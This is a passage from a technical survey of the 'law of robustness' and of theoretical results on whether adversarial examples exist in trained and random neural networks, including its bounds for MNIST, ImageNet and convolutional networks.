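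Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments on MNIST but called the comparison highly speculative. In work by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. The law suggests a threshold of order mn, or 47 million parameters for n = 784. Replacing n with an effective dimension between 15 and 150 lowers the threshold to between one and ten million. They used the same reasoning to estimate a threshold of 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, well above the 0.1 to 1 billion in robust networks of the time. Wu and colleagues, whose threshold is of order m, cite CIFAR-10, where networks with a million parameters can fit 50,000 images robustly. These comparisons cannot distinguish between the two laws, because both thresholds omit constants and the effective dimension is uncertain.

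### Newer versions of the law

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that a two-layer network with h hidden neurons needs L of order √(m/h), however large its weights are. Each neuron has about n weights, so p is about hn and the conjecture matches √(mn/p). Wu and colleagues describe their result as confirming the conjecture for weights of moderate size, but they use the number of parameters where the conjecture uses the number of neurons. In terms of neurons, their bound is √(m/(hn)), which is weaker than the conjecture by a factor of √n.

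*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, when the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere. Because the weights are unlimited, the proof counts functions rather than parameter settings. Each neuron in a two-layer ReLU network changes the network's slope abruptly along a flat surface, and the changes along two different surfaces cannot cancel everywhere. If the whole function has Lipschitz constant L, the change at each surface is therefore at most of order L, which limits the number of substantially different functions. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that the law fails for three-layer networks with unlimited weights, so this argument cannot extend to all deeper networks.

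A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so its Lipschitz constant L is infinite. One can instead measure L on the score that determines the label, but multiplying the score by 10 multiplies L by 10 without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replaced L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They showed that for a classifier that fits noisy labels, this distance is at most of order √(p/(mn)), which is 0.146 for a million parameters in the MNIST example. They assume isoperimetry, p at least as large as m, and a finite set of possible classifiers, and they argue that some assumption on the inputs is unavoidable.

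Average distance is more closely related to adversarial risk than the steepest slope is. However, for a single isoperimetric distribution, the blow-up argument often gives a stronger limit. With Gaussian inputs of typical length 1 and n = 784, any classifier that uses its two labels equally often has an average distance of at most 0.029, regardless of p. The new theorem matters for mixtures of distributions and for classifiers that give nearly every input the same label and memorise the exceptions.

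*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines how steepness relates to robustness on new images, a question that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. Suppose a model with Lipschitz constant L fits all the noisy training labels exactly. Under attacks of size b, its average squared error is at most (Lb)² on the training set but at least σ² on new inputs. With σ = 0.3, L = 2 and b = 0.1, these bounds are 0.04 and 0.09. A smooth model that memorises noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is on new inputs. The paper's general bound for L has the same order, m^(1/n), as that of Wu and colleagues. Its bound for models with small errors also depends on the size of the attack.

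### Networks with random weights

The input can be fixed instead of random if the network is random. The simplest case is a linear classifier that outputs the sign of w · x, where the n coordinates of w are independent standard Gaussians. Its boundary is a randomly oriented hyperplane through the origin. For any fixed image x, regardless of the distribution it came from, the distance to the boundary is about |Z|/√n times the length of x, where Z is a standard Gaussian. For half of all such classifiers, a change of 2.4% of the image's length is enough to flip the label at n = 784, and 0.17% is enough at n = 150,528.

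Several papers extended this to deep networks with random weights. Daniely and Shacham proved it for fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues, following work by Bubeck and colleagues on two-layer networks, allowed almost any layer widths, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. They also showed that a single gradient step finds the altered input. Montanari and Wu, in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), removed the remaining condition on the widths.

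*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* covers convolutional networks and has a simpler proof. Rotating all the weight vectors in a random first layer does not change their distribution, so a random network applied to a fixed image behaves like a fixed network applied to a randomly rotated image. Random rotations concentrate, so if the network gives each sign to a sizeable share of the rotated images, most rotated images lie close to one that the network gives the opposite sign. For activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), negating the input negates the output, so the two signs have equal shares.

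With such activations, only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can have any structure and any weights that do not depend on the first layer. For ReLU activations, the theorem requires every layer to be random and the number of layers to be fixed.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so the proof must rotate the contents of every position in the same way. The relevant dimension is then the number k of values at each position instead of n. With probability 99%, a change of at most

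$$\frac{13\,r}{\sqrt{k-2}}$$

times the image's length flips the sign (or the output was exactly 0 to begin with). The factor r is at most 1, and it equals 1 when all positions contain multiples of the same pattern.

A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, which is too few for a useful guarantee. A first layer that processes separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 values per patch. If the 196 patches of an image were unrelated, r would be about 0.11 and the required change about 5% of the image's length. In a real photograph, the patches share much of their brightness and colour, so r is probably closer to 1 and the bound closer to 47%. A fully connected first layer treats the whole photograph as one position, which gives a bound of 3.4%. The exact figure for the random linear classifier is 0.66%, so the general theorem is loose by a factor of about five.

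The guarantee applies to an image chosen before the weights. Covering a million such images at once with 99% probability requires replacing 13 with about 25. Unlike the earlier papers, this one gives no method for finding the altered image.

The main limitation is that nobody uses a network with purely random weights to classify photographs. Its labels are arbitrary, so a changed label is not a meaningful error. Training adjusts the weights to the images, so an image no longer points in a random direction relative to the network, and the rotation argument fails. Freezing a random first layer does not help, because training makes the later layers depend on that particular layer. Melamed and colleagues' theorem applies after training, but only to data in a linear subspace, where training leaves the parts of the weights perpendicular to the subspace at their random starting values.
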